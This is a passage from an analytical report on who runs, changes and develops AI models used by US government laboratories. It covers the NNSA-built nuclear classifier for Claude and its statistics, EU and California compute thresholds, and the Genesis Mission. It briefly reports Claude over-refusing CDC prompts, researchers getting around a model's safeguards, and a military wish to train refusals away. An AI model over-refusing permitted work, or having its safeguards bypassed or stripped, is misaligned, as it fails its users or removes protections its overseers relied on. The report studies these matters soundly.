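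Relations had begun to improve well before the August ruling. In April, Anthropic briefed officials at several agencies on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and Amodei held talks at the White House about working together on it. Lin cited these contacts as further evidence that the government did not regard the company as a saboteur.

### Who can run, change, refuse and withdraw a model

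When a company's model runs on a government machine, control of the model consists of at least four powers, and the company and the government each hold some of them.

The laboratory runs the model on Venado, so it decides when the model is available and who may use it. With an online service, the company or its cloud provider runs the model, and the customer can decide only which of its own staff may send questions.

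The power to change a model is more evenly divided. Los Alamos has the skill and computing power to fine-tune o3, though its contract may forbid it. OpenAI can no longer alter the copy on Venado, but only it can produce the next official version. The Pentagon's argument about poisoned updates was about this power to produce new versions, which a company keeps even when it has no access to the customer's network.

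The ability to refuse is easy to overlook because part of it is trained into the model and goes wherever the weights go. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Limits in a contract are weaker on a closed network. In the Pentagon's case, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two limits it had insisted on.

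Governments know that trained refusals limit how they can use a model. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, revealed that the military had sought a model with "minimal refusal rates". A customer that has the weights may not have to ask, since it can try to train the refusals away itself, although that goes beyond hosting the model.

A service and a hosted copy differ most when a model is withdrawn. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), Anthropic said the ban forced it to take both models down for everyone. It restored Fable 5 to the public more than two weeks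 later, but Mythos 5 only to American organisations that the government had approved. A laboratory that relied on either model as a service would have lost it overnight, even if nobody objected to its work, while a copy on a closed machine would have kept running.

Hosting a model gives a laboratory much less protection from its own government. If the president had wanted o3 removed from Venado, DOE could have told Los Alamos to remove it. The February order made no exception for models on government machines, and the Pentagon told its own units to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days.

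An exemption for models "under government control" would therefore be ambiguous. The government controls o3 on Venado in the sense that it runs the model and can stop it, but OpenAI decided most of what the model is able and willing to do before delivering it. The government still has a much stronger claim to control the model than to have developed it.

The split also creates a problem for any treaty that places duties on developers. Suppose a treaty required developers to watch for dangerous uses of their models and report them. OpenAI could not do this for the copy of o3 on Venado unless the laboratory gave OpenAI's cleared staff access to the records. Los Alamos could do it easily, but would not have to if the treaty exempted government operators.

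## A safeguard built jointly by Anthropic and the NNSA

OpenAI gave Los Alamos a finished model to run, whereas Anthropic says it "co-developed" a new classifier with the NNSA and DOE's national laboratories. A classifier is an AI system that sorts content into categories, and this one is meant to spot conversations in which someone may be using Claude to help make a nuclear weapon. If Anthropic's description is accurate, a government agency helped build part of a commercial AI product, which raises the question of whether it also helped develop Claude.

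### Testing Claude in a secret environment

Much of the most dangerous knowledge about nuclear weapons is classified, so a company's staff may not recognise a dangerous answer, but the NNSA's specialists can. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that these specialists began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, attacking the model to find its weaknesses. They worked in a top-secret environment, where Anthropic believed no frontier model had been used before. The pilot later included the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. In October 2024, President Biden called on DOE and other agencies to test AI models in classified settings.

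Anthropic relied heavily on this arrangement. It said in the May 2025 system card for its Claude 4 models (a report on their abilities and risks) that it ran no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own. It dated the formal partnership to February 2024, two months before the date it has given elsewhere for the start of testing.

To protect nuclear secrets, the NNSA gave Anthropic only "high-level metrics and guidance" about what it found, and Anthropic did not publish the results. The government may therefore know more than Anthropic about one of Claude's most dangerous potential abilities.

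### From a list of warning signs to a filter

After a year of testing, Anthropic and the NNSA began working to reduce the risk as well as measure it. Anthropic described the process in August 2025. The NNSA drew up a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could see. Anthropic's policy and safeguards staff turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as they happen, much like a spam filter does with email.

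Anthropic and the NNSA needed conversations to test the classifier, but neither could freely share the ones it had, because the NNSA had to keep some information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Anthropic instead used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial ones, some concerning and some benign. A company spokesperson put the number at more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*.

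Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response, and the two repeated the process. Anthropic then used the classifier experimentally on a percentage of real Claude traffic.

Anthropic described the artificial prompts as a way to check the classifier, but Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the company also used them for training. If Anthropic used the same prompts for both, the classifier's score would overstate how well it handles unfamiliar ones. Repeatedly adjusting the classifier against the same test prompts can also inflate its score, and Anthropic did not say whether it kept a fresh set for the final test.

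### What the test results imply

The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, missed the other 5.2%, and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios at first reported the 5.2% as benign conversations that the classifier had wrongly flagged, but later corrected this.

These figures are enough to estimate how many of the test prompts were harmful. The classifier flagged no benign prompts, so every mistake was a missed harmful prompt. These misses made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so about 73% of the prompts were harmful (0.038 / 0.052). Of the 300 or so prompts, about 220 were harmful and only about 80 were benign. The classifier missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

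Eighty benign prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If a classifier wrongly flags a fraction *f* of benign prompts, the chance that it flags none of 80 is (1 − *f*)^80. When *f* is 3.7%, that chance is about 5%, so at 95% confidence a perfect score still allows a false-positive rate of up to nearly 4%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 benign prompts with no false flags. The detection rate is also uncertain, since 11 misses in 220 are compatible with a true miss rate of about 3% to 9%.

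A false-positive rate of a few per cent would be a serious problem in real use, because harmful conversations are rare. Suppose that people have a million conversations with Claude about nuclear topics and that 100 of them are harmful. (These numbers are invented.) The classifier would catch about 95 of the 100, but the number of false flags would depend enormously on a rate that the test could not measure:

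| Share of harmless conversations wrongly flagged | False flags | Flags that are genuine | Chance of no false flags among 80 benign test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | about 37,000 | 1 in 390 | 5% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 1 in 12 | 92% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | about half | 99% |

The classifier would be nearly useless to a reviewer in the top row and very helpful in the bottom row, but a perfect score on the benign prompts is almost as likely with a false-positive rate of 0.1% as with a rate of 0.01%.

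The overall accuracy of 96.2% is even less informative because it depends on the mix of prompts. A filter that labeled every prompt harmless would detect no harmful ones, yet it would score 99.99% on the hypothetical traffic, compared with 27% in Anthropic's test.

### False flags in real conversations

Anthropic called its testing preliminary but took the results to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate discussions. In real traffic, however, the classifier soon flagged some conversations that were only about events in the Middle East that had put nuclear weapons in the news.

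Anthropic corrected these mistakes with a second tool, hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together. A question about a country's nuclear programme may look suspicious alone, but much less so when reviewed with many others about the same week's news. With this context, the system correctly classified the conversations as harmless.

A second stage can clear false flags before they cause trouble, but it can't catch harmful conversations that the classifier misses, because those never reach it.

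The best evidence that the classifier catches real attempts comes from Anthropic's red-teamers. They did not know the classifier was running when it flagged the deliberately concerning prompts they were sending Claude as part of their routine work. This was a more natural test than the artificial prompts, but Anthropic did not say how many attempts there were. The company also reported that the classifier performed well on ordinary traffic, but published no error rates for that traffic.

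### Whether Claude had any secrets to reveal

Some critics doubted that the classifier protected anything. *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* (Gault, WIRED, October 2025) includes criticism from Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety. According to the institute's page about the article, she thinks Anthropic's promise amounts to a magic trick and security theatre. She argued that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

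The same reasoning casts doubt on the NNSA's testing. If a year of probing produced no dangerous answers, that could mean either that Claude's safeguards were good or that Claude had no dangerous knowledge to reveal. A model without such knowledge would pass a careless test as easily as a thorough one, so passing cannot show that the testers asked the right questions. This could affect the classifier as well, because the NNSA drew on its red-teaming when it chose the indicators. The list could have left out methods that fail on a model without dangerous knowledge but might work on a more knowledgeable one.

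Anthropic's case for the classifier is mostly that it should be in place before future models need it. In August 2025, the company said it needed to watch for dangerous technical knowledge as models became more capable. It had made a similar argument in October 2024, writing that frontier models were "substantially closer" to posing real risks in areas including nuclear weapons, as CITP Blog's *AI “Born Secret”?* recounts.

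A model may also be able to produce secrets without having seen any. The CITP Blog gives the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work. A paper design is far from a working bomb, but the case suggests that a model trained only on public documents could produce something the government would want to keep secret.

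The classifier may also be useful when Claude has nothing dangerous to offer, because it labels conversations and can therefore alert Anthropic to a person who keeps asking how to build a weapon. Khlaaf's objection is therefore stronger against the claim that the classifier protects nuclear secrets than against its use for finding suspicious users. Her doubts about the testing are harder to answer, particularly while the results remain secret.

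### Other companies and the work in 2026

Anthropic promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier model developers, and its spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the tool. The announcement named no company that had agreed to use it. Another developer could copy the general method, but it would probably need its own arrangement with the NNSA to receive the indicators and have its labels checked. Anthropic described the method as one for companies to use "in partnership with NNSA".

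The president's February 2026 order against Anthropic put that partnership in doubt. In early March an NNSA spokesperson said DOE was reviewing all its contracts with the company and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). It is unclear whether the joint nuclear work resumed after a court suspended the order later that month.

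The dispute was less of a threat to the classifier itself, because Anthropic runs it on its own service and can keep using it without help from any agency. But Anthropic would need the NNSA for new indicators based on classified knowledge, or for an expert check of a revised version.

Anthropic has since looked for more expertise of its own, and by July 2026 it was hiring analysts to work on nuclear, chemical and biological harm, according to *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026). That September, the risk evaluation summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covered chemical and biological risks but not nuclear ones. This is weak evidence that nuclear testing had stopped, because the company had kept its earlier nuclear results private.

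### Contributing, evaluating and developing

The NNSA tested Claude and helped to build the classifier. Neither activity made it a developer of Claude, though the reasons differ.

Evaluating a model shows what it can do without changing its weights. The consulting firm Deloitte did comparable work for Anthropic on biological weapons. In one trial, people had up to two days to plan how to acquire such a weapon, and Deloitte graded the plans. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic had judged the risk acceptable at a ratio of up to 2.8, but it considered this result too close to that limit to be reassuring and released the model with stricter protections. Deloitte's work influenced an important decision about Claude, but hardly anyone would call Deloitte its developer.

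The distinction between evaluating a model and developing it matters more now that governments want to examine many models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order to set up a voluntary system in which the government could vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). If evaluation counted as development, any model a company volunteered for vetting would count as government-developed.

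US agencies have also worked with Anthropic to look for weaknesses in the government's own computer systems. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the National Security Agency, said that the company's tool had broken into almost all of the classified systems within hours. The government supplied the target and would have learned a lot about both its networks and the model, but it played no part in giving the model those skills.

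The NNSA has a much better claim to have developed the classifier. It supplied the indicators and example prompts, and its specialists judged whether the labels were right. Without this help, Anthropic could probably have built some kind of nuclear filter, but it would have known less about what to look for.

Even so, Anthropic wrote the classifier and runs it. The NNSA reviewed results, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that officials directed Anthropic's engineers day to day, the kind of supervision that mattered to the Supreme Court in the Ohio injury case. "Jointly developed" seems a fair description of the classifier, as long as it doesn't imply that both sides did the same kind of work. The national laboratories' role is harder to judge because Anthropic credited them without explaining what they did.

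Helping to build the classifier did not make the NNSA a co-developer of Claude. The classifier is a separate AI system that scans Claude's conversations, and Anthropic reported no change to Claude's weights as part of the project. Claude would have the same abilities if Anthropic switched the classifier off.

A treaty that exempted any "AI system" that a government had developed in whole or in part could blur this distinction. The public version of Claude is a system that combines a model with filters, and the NNSA helped build one of the filters. Anthropic could then argue that its main commercial product was exempt because of a safety feature that monitors a fraction of the product's traffic. Limiting the exemption to the component the government helped develop would prevent this.

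There would be a stronger case that the NNSA helped develop Claude if Anthropic had used the agency's indicators to train Claude to refuse certain questions, because the government's knowledge would then have helped shape the model's weights. But Anthropic would still have done the training, and it would have restricted which questions Claude would answer. By contrast, a weapons laboratory that trained a model on the laboratory's own test data would be giving the model an ability that the company had not given it.

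## When adapting a model amounts to developing one

The simplest ways to adapt a company's model leave its weights unchanged. A laboratory can give the model instructions, documents or software to work with, and these may help its users more than a round of training would. But these additions are weak grounds for calling the laboratory the model's developer, because the model is still the one the company delivered.

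### Instructions, documents and agents

The lightest adaptation is an instruction. The laboratory writes a few paragraphs, perhaps about which units to use or which safety rules apply, and its software adds them before every question. If someone deletes the paragraphs, the next user gets the company's original model.

Document retrieval is similar. A search program finds passages in a library that are relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a team from Los Alamos and the chip company NVIDIA, tested this on 250 questions about inertial confinement fusion, in which a laser or another driver crushes a fuel capsule until its atoms fuse. Gemma 4, a small model, scored 34.7 out of 100 without documents and about 49 with them. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.4 rose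 from 63.2 to 64.5 at best, a difference that could easily be chance.

The library gave GPT-5.4 little new information, probably because the model had learned most of the published physics in training. A frontier model is unlikely to have been trained on classified test results, however, so a library of them might help it as much as the public library helped Gemma.

A laboratory can also connect the model to tools. An agent is a program that runs a model in a loop. The model writes a command, the program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which writes the next command. Shachar, Fernández-Godino and colleagues (2025), from Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, describe an elaborate case in *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy*. Their system, MADA, divides a goal written in ordinary English among agents that edit the input files of a fusion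 code, submit jobs to a supercomputer and study the results. In one demonstration, MADA tried 20 capsule designs in each of nine rounds, and by the ninth, every design passed the threshold for simulated ignition.

MADA's designers did this with "no additional training of the language model". *URSA* (Grosskopf, Bent and colleagues, 2025) introduced a similar Los Alamos package, which the laboratory has since made the core of a larger project. Its agents can use either a company's frontier model or scientific models that Los Alamos trained itself, according to the laboratory's *ArtIMis* page. The laboratories plainly developed these systems, so a clause that exempts government-developed "systems" might well cover them. A clause that exempts only government-developed "models" would not cover the company's model inside MADA, because building a system around that model does not make it government-developed.

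### Training that changes the weights

Fine-tuning changes what the model computes, but engineers can keep their changes separate from the original. In the usual method, low-rank adaptation, they freeze the company's weights and train a small set of extra numbers that the computer adds when the model runs. Suppose one layer of the model is a grid *W* of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, or 100 million numbers. The engineers train two thin grids, *B* (10,000 by 16) and *A* (16 by 10,000), and the model uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. The thin grids hold 320,000 numbers in total, about 0.3% as many as *W*. Engineers can store them in a small separate file and restore the company's model by removing it.

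Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. It produces a new file as large as the old one, with the laboratory's contribution spread throughout it.

Continued pretraining also changes the whole file, but it uses a large body of raw documents instead of worked examples. The model learns to predict the next word in them, as it did in its original training. Radha and colleagues used both methods to make Prospero, a fusion model. They started from a 49-billion-parameter model with open weights, which anyone may download. NVIDIA had derived that model from Meta's Llama, so three organisations contributed to the result.

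The team first trained the model on about 1.3 million scientific documents, or 17 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In an intermediate run, this training made the model worse at general science, mainly because it left more and more questions unanswered. Fine-tuning reversed the decline. The final recipe used about a million worked examples, more than four-fifths of them in general mathematics and science. Prospero scored about 40 on the fusion questions, compared with 30 for the model it came from and 69 for Claude Sonnet 5 without any adaptation.

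The study did not separate the effects of the two kinds of training, so the 17 billion tokens may have contributed little. Radha and colleagues advise researchers to check what knowledge existing models already contain before doing more training. But they expect training to be important in "proprietary domains", where outside models have had little data to learn from, and nuclear weapons work is surely one of those domains.

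The last method, distillation, trains a second model on the first one's answers. The second model contains none of the first one's weights but may gain much of its ability. MADA includes something similar, a small neural network trained on about 3,000 runs of the fusion code. The network contains none of the code's equations, yet it predicts in microseconds what the code takes minutes to calculate.

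Distillation separates training a model from supplying what it learns, two parts of development that usually go together. If a laboratory distilled OpenAI's o3 into a new model, the laboratory would train every weight, but much of what the new model learned would come from o3. A treaty that defined the developer as whoever ran the training would treat the laboratory as the sole developer. That would make distillation an attractive way for a government to turn a company's model into its own, at least if the company's contract allowed it.

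### Whether anyone has trained a closed model on secrets

There appears to be no public evidence that anyone has fine-tuned a company's closed model on classified data. Prospero is the closest well-documented case, but its starting weights were open and its training documents came from public collections, as NVIDIA also explains in *Pioneering AI Co-Scientists for Fusion Research and Cancer Treatment*.

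The Genesis Mission will apply AI to DOE's archive of classified experiments and weapons tests, according to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. The article names no company model, and a retrieval system could search the archive without training a model. A laboratory that had trained o3 on weapons data would have good reasons not to announce it, so the lack of evidence for such training is only a weak reason to think it hasn't happened.

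### The European one-third criterion

Regulators have already had to decide when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it. The European Union's AI Act places duties on a general-purpose model's "provider", which can be a company or a public authority. The Act acknowledges that fine-tuning can produce a new model but does not specify when whoever modified the model becomes the new model's provider.

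*Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2025) treats a modifier as the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

Modifiers often can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, so the guidelines provide two fixed thresholds to use instead. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The Commission conceded that few modifications may meet the criterion at present and said it was meant mainly for future ones. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court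 of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

The criterion applies only to a modifier that is separate from the original provider and not working on its behalf. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that work the original provider does itself, or has others do for it, stays part of the same model's life cycle. If Los Alamos fine-tuned o3 as OpenAI's contractor, the result would still be OpenAI's model under this approach, however long the training took.

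It also matters who modified the model. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor, for example when a customer fine-tunes a model through a company's online service, supplying the data while the company keeps the weights. A laboratory that trained the model on its own closed machine would have a much better claim to be the modifier.

The Act's definition of a provider also covers a body that has a model developed for it and then puts the model on the market under its own name. This part of the definition may suit governments better. A treaty with similar wording could treat a model that DOE ordered from a company as DOE's, but it would have to drop the market requirement, because a secret weapons model is never put on the market.

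### California's running total

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), now law, instead defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.) A model that took 9.5 × 10^25 operations to train would exceed the threshold after another 10^25 of fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuning used far less than a third of the operations in the original training.

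This rule determines when a model is large enough to regulate, but it is less helpful in determining who developed it. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained such a model, or started to, and who has used or intends to use the required computing power. Suppose a company trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and a laboratory fine-tuned it for a few minutes. If the company's operations count towards the laboratory's total, the laboratory becomes a frontier developer after only minutes of training. If only the laboratory's own operations count, it falls far short of the required 10^26. The phrase "the person has used" favours the second reading, but this is an inference, as the statute does not expressly address outside parties that modify a model.

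An earlier California bill, which never became law, defined modification much more broadly. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the definition covered changing a model's capabilities "by any means", which included giving the model tools or data, removing its safeguards and building it into other software. Under that definition, MADA would have been a modification of the model inside it. The definition fairly describes how laboratories change what a model can do, but it would be a poor test of who developed a model, because a customer who attached a search engine could count as the developer.

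### How large a third is

The one-third criterion is less moderate than it sounds. For example, a frontier model might have taken 10^26 operations to train, and a laboratory might have a machine capable of 10^19 operations per second, about what Vox reported for Venado. If training used 40% of that speed, it would run at 4 × 10^18 operations per second.

Each training step takes roughly six operations per parameter per token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights. The total is therefore about

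6 × (active parameters) × (tokens),

where the active parameters are the weights that the model uses for each token. For a model with 100 billion active parameters and a billion tokens of laboratory documents, this gives 6 × 10^11 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^20 operations. Prospero's continued pretraining, by the same formula, took about 5 × 10^21.

| Training run | Operations | Time on the assumed machine |
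|---|---|---|
| The whole frontier model | 10^26 | 289 days |
| A third of that | 3.3 × 10^25 | 96 days |
| A third of a 10^25 model | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10 days |
| Prospero's continued pretraining | 5 × 10^21 | 21 minutes |
| Fine-tuning on a billion tokens | 6 × 10^20 | 150 seconds |

The times in the bottom two rows are idealised. A project rarely gets a whole supercomputer, and Prospero's pretraining would have taken about a day and a half on a hundredth of this one. Engineers also repeat runs that fail, and experts may need months to prepare the data. Still, the fine-tuning run is about 55,000 times too small to meet the one-third criterion. To meet it with documents alone, the laboratory would need about 56 trillion tokens, likely far more than any archive of weapons reports contains.

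Prospero would fall short of even the lower fallback threshold, 3.3 × 10^22. Its continued pretraining used about 15% of that compute, and its fine-tuning examples would have had to average about 90,000 tokens each to make up the difference.

A laboratory could use far more computation through reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own practice attempts and does not need new documents. Weapons laboratories are unusually well equipped for this because their simulation codes could score millions of attempted designs. Radha and colleagues propose reinforcement learning as a next step for Prospero. A long reinforcement learning campaign might eventually reach a third of the original compute, though nobody has reported one at a laboratory.

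### Whether compute is the right measure

Training compute is a useful test because a laboratory can estimate it from the model's size and the amount of training data, or from the machine's logs, and the result does not depend on anyone's opinion of how much the model improved. The test also prevents a customer from claiming to have developed a model after a few hours of fine-tuning. The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but has so far found no better one.

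The sensitivity of training data has little to do with its size. A few thousand pages on how a particular warhead failed in a test would be a tiny amount of training data, but they could be the most dangerous the model ever processed. The 150-second run might therefore add the one ability that states most wanted to control. Prospero is some evidence for this, since a small amount of training raised its score by a third. It isn't proof, because fusion papers are public and the original model had already learned part of their contents.

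Recent progress in training has also weakened the link between compute and ability. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it is comparable with the count in California law, under which most of the year's Claude models are not frontier models.

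Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a regulatory training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models if used alone, the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*. He said the company had been recommending 10^25 since June, and he expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

Frontier models trained with less compute would make the one-third criterion easier to meet. A third of a 10^25 run takes ten days on the assumed machine, compared with 96 for a third of a 10^26 run. If an exemption depended on meeting the criterion, a government could train a company's model for ten days on material of no particular use and then call itself the developer. In Europe, a modifier gains nothing by padding its compute, because crossing the threshold brings duties. An exemption would give modifiers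 a reason to cross it, so drafters should be careful about borrowing the European threshold.

Another way to judge who developed a model's skill is to test the model before and after adaptation. On the fusion questions, Prospero improved on 169, stayed the same on 28 and got worse on 53. The model the team started with already achieved roughly three-quarters of Prospero's final score. By this measure, earlier developers supplied most of Prospero's skill in fusion, and the laboratory and NVIDIA developed the rest. For a skill that depends on secret data, the starting model might score close to zero, in which case the laboratory would have developed nearly all of the skill.

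Such tests help answer a narrower question than "who developed the model?", but often a more useful one. A general measure would miss the change. Pretraining loss, for example, which Kaplan discusses as a way to pace AI development, measures how well a model predicts text. Its average over ordinary text would hardly change if the model learned one narrow secret subject. Somebody has to write a specialised test, however, and only people with access to the secrets could write one for weapons physics.

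The most defensible position is probably to use compute and tests of particular abilities for different purposes. Compute is decent evidence of who developed a model as a whole, and by that measure a company's model remains the company's after any fine-tuning a laboratory is likely to do. A test of particular abilities can show that the laboratory developed something important within the model. European law already allows such a split. When a modifier becomes the provider of a new model, its duties normally cover only the modification, except with the most powerful models.

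### Nuclear secrets in the weights

Training on weapons data could have a legal effect unrelated to compute. Congress created a category of secrets called Restricted Data in 1946, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept it with a revised definition. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and on the use of that material to produce energy. Data stay in the category until the government formally removes them.

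Most American secrets become classified only when an official decides to classify them under a presidential order, but the Act makes Restricted Data secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out. People therefore call it "born secret". How far the government can enforce this against private citizens is uncertain. In 1979 it got a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but it dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

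The Act does not mention model weights, so their status has to be inferred. Language models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, so a model trained on Restricted Data may contain some of it in recoverable form. A reviewer could not remove the secret parts the way one blacks out lines in a report. Radha and colleagues note that once information is in the weights, it is difficult to trace an answer back to its source. DOE would therefore have a strong reason to treat the whole file of altered weights as Restricted Data.

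A model's weights can be "data concerning" a weapon even though they are a list of billions of numbers, because anyone who runs the model can query it. An encrypted blueprint is likewise still a blueprint to anyone with the key. A stronger objection to treating weights this way is that some training would leave no secrets in them, for instance if a laboratory used classified reports only to teach the model their format. DOE could test such a model and release it, but a test that found no secrets would prove little, and a mistake could be irreversible.

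How much of the model becomes secret would depend on the method of adaptation. With retrieval, the secrets stay in the document library and the company's weights don't change. The laboratory can also limit which documents each user can access. Low-rank adaptation would put the secrets in a small added file and also leave the original weights unchanged. Full fine-tuning and continued pretraining would make the entire weights file sensitive. A company that hoped to recover its model at the end of a contract would therefore have reason to insist on retrieval or low-rank adaptation.

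If the whole file became Restricted Data, the company might hold title to a file it could not take away. It could not sell the altered model, install it for another customer or show it to staff who lacked the right clearance. It would still have its own copy of the original weights, but it could not profit from what the laboratory had added. Whether the company would hold title depends on the contract and on the rules for inventions and data at the laboratories.

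Classifying a model's weights would give a government control over them, but would not by itself show that the government had developed the model. Similarly, when officials classified a Princeton student's bomb design in the 1970s, they did not become its designers.

However, other parties to a treaty would find it hard to check a better argument. Inspectors without clearance could not examine the weights or ask the model about weapons. They might confirm from power use or machine records that a laboratory had trained a model for 96 days, but a run of 150 seconds would leave little evidence, and they would have to take the government's word for what it had added.

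## The Genesis Mission and models trained at laboratories

A laboratory that trains its own model, rather than adapting a company's, has a much better claim to be the developer. President Trump's Genesis Mission should eventually produce models of both kinds. So far the laboratories' own models have been small or specialised, and DOE is working with a company to develop the most ambitious model it has announced.

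### The executive order

Trump signed the order on 24 November 2025. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the Secretary of Energy must "establish and operate" an American Science and Security Platform with six components:

- supercomputers and secure cloud services that can train large models, run them and carry out simulations
- AI agents that explore designs, evaluate experiments and automate research
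- predictive models, simulation models and design tools
- foundation models for particular scientific domains
- secure access to federal, company-owned, open and synthetic datasets
- tools for automated experiments and manufacturing.

A foundation model can be adapted to many tasks, and a domain-specific one covers a single field, such as chemistry. A central aim of the order is to train these models on federal scientific data, but the order does not specify who will train them. Laboratory staff, a company or a university could all use the same supercomputer, and each could train a model from scratch or build on an existing one.

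Section 5(c) of the order requires DOE to set up ways to work with outside organisations that have advanced AI, data, computing or scientific expertise. It specifically mentions cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) and user facility partnerships. A CRADA is a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside party. In a user facility partnership, outsiders bring their own project to a laboratory's equipment. The choice affects who counts as the developer, because both sides normally work on a CRADA project, whereas a facility's user may do all the training and need only the machine.

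The same section requires standard agreements for using data and sharing models, an intellectual property policy, and strict security rules for outsiders, including vetting.

The order provided no money (McKenzie, 2025, *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*), so DOE had to rely on existing funds, on any money Congress might add and on its partners.

### What DOE delivered, and when

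Most of the early deadlines were for lists and reviews. DOE had 60 days to propose at least 20 national challenges, and it unveiled 26 in February 2026. It also had to list its computing resources within 90 days, choose a first set of data and models within 120, and review its robotic laboratories within 240. The order does not require DOE to publish any of this work, so outsiders can't easily check it.

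The most important deadline was 21 August 2026, 270 days after the order, when the Secretary had to "seek to demonstrate an initial operating capability" of the platform for at least one challenge. Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who directs the mission, had promised a basic working version during 2026, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026).

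DOE presented the platform on 22 July, a month early, at a summit in a Washington hotel. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reported that the audience watched a video, which started after several delays. Bordoloi (2026), in *DOE Unveils Genesis Mission Platform Demo at Technology Summit*, noted that this was the first public demonstration and that DOE had recorded it in advance. About 278 research teams were to get access to the platform later.

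A recorded demonstration shows what software can do, but it is poor evidence that scientists were already using the platform on one of the challenges. On 18 September, DOE's web page *The Genesis Mission* (2025) still described the mission as "building" the platform. However, engineers often keep building a system long after its first version works, and the order only asked the Secretary to "seek to" demonstrate one. DOE probably met that weak requirement, but it has not shown publicly that the platform was in operation by 21 August.

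The first annual report was due on 24 November 2026. It has to cover the platform's status, the research results, and the "scope and outcomes" of partnerships with companies, so it could include many details about who is training which models. But the Secretary sends it to the President through two White House officials, and nobody has to publish it, so the lack of a public version doesn't show that DOE missed the deadline.

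### What the companies agreed to

On 18 December 2025, DOE announced that 24 organisations had signed memoranda of understanding, which usually record an intention to cooperate without creating firm obligations. The signatories listed in DOE's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, as well as the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Intel. Some already had projects with DOE or its laboratories, while others had only expressed interest.

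OpenAI's memorandum with the Department of Energy sets up a framework for sharing information and coordinating work in areas that might include fusion energy. Any project would need a further agreement to define its scope and rules, according to OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025).

Anthropic announced a "multi-year partnership" that could affect all 17 laboratories, but it described the terms tentatively. The company "seeks to provide" DOE researchers with Claude and a team of engineers, who could build agents, connect Claude to scientific instruments, and write packages of instructions for particular research tasks. Anthropic described any further arrangements as "potential".

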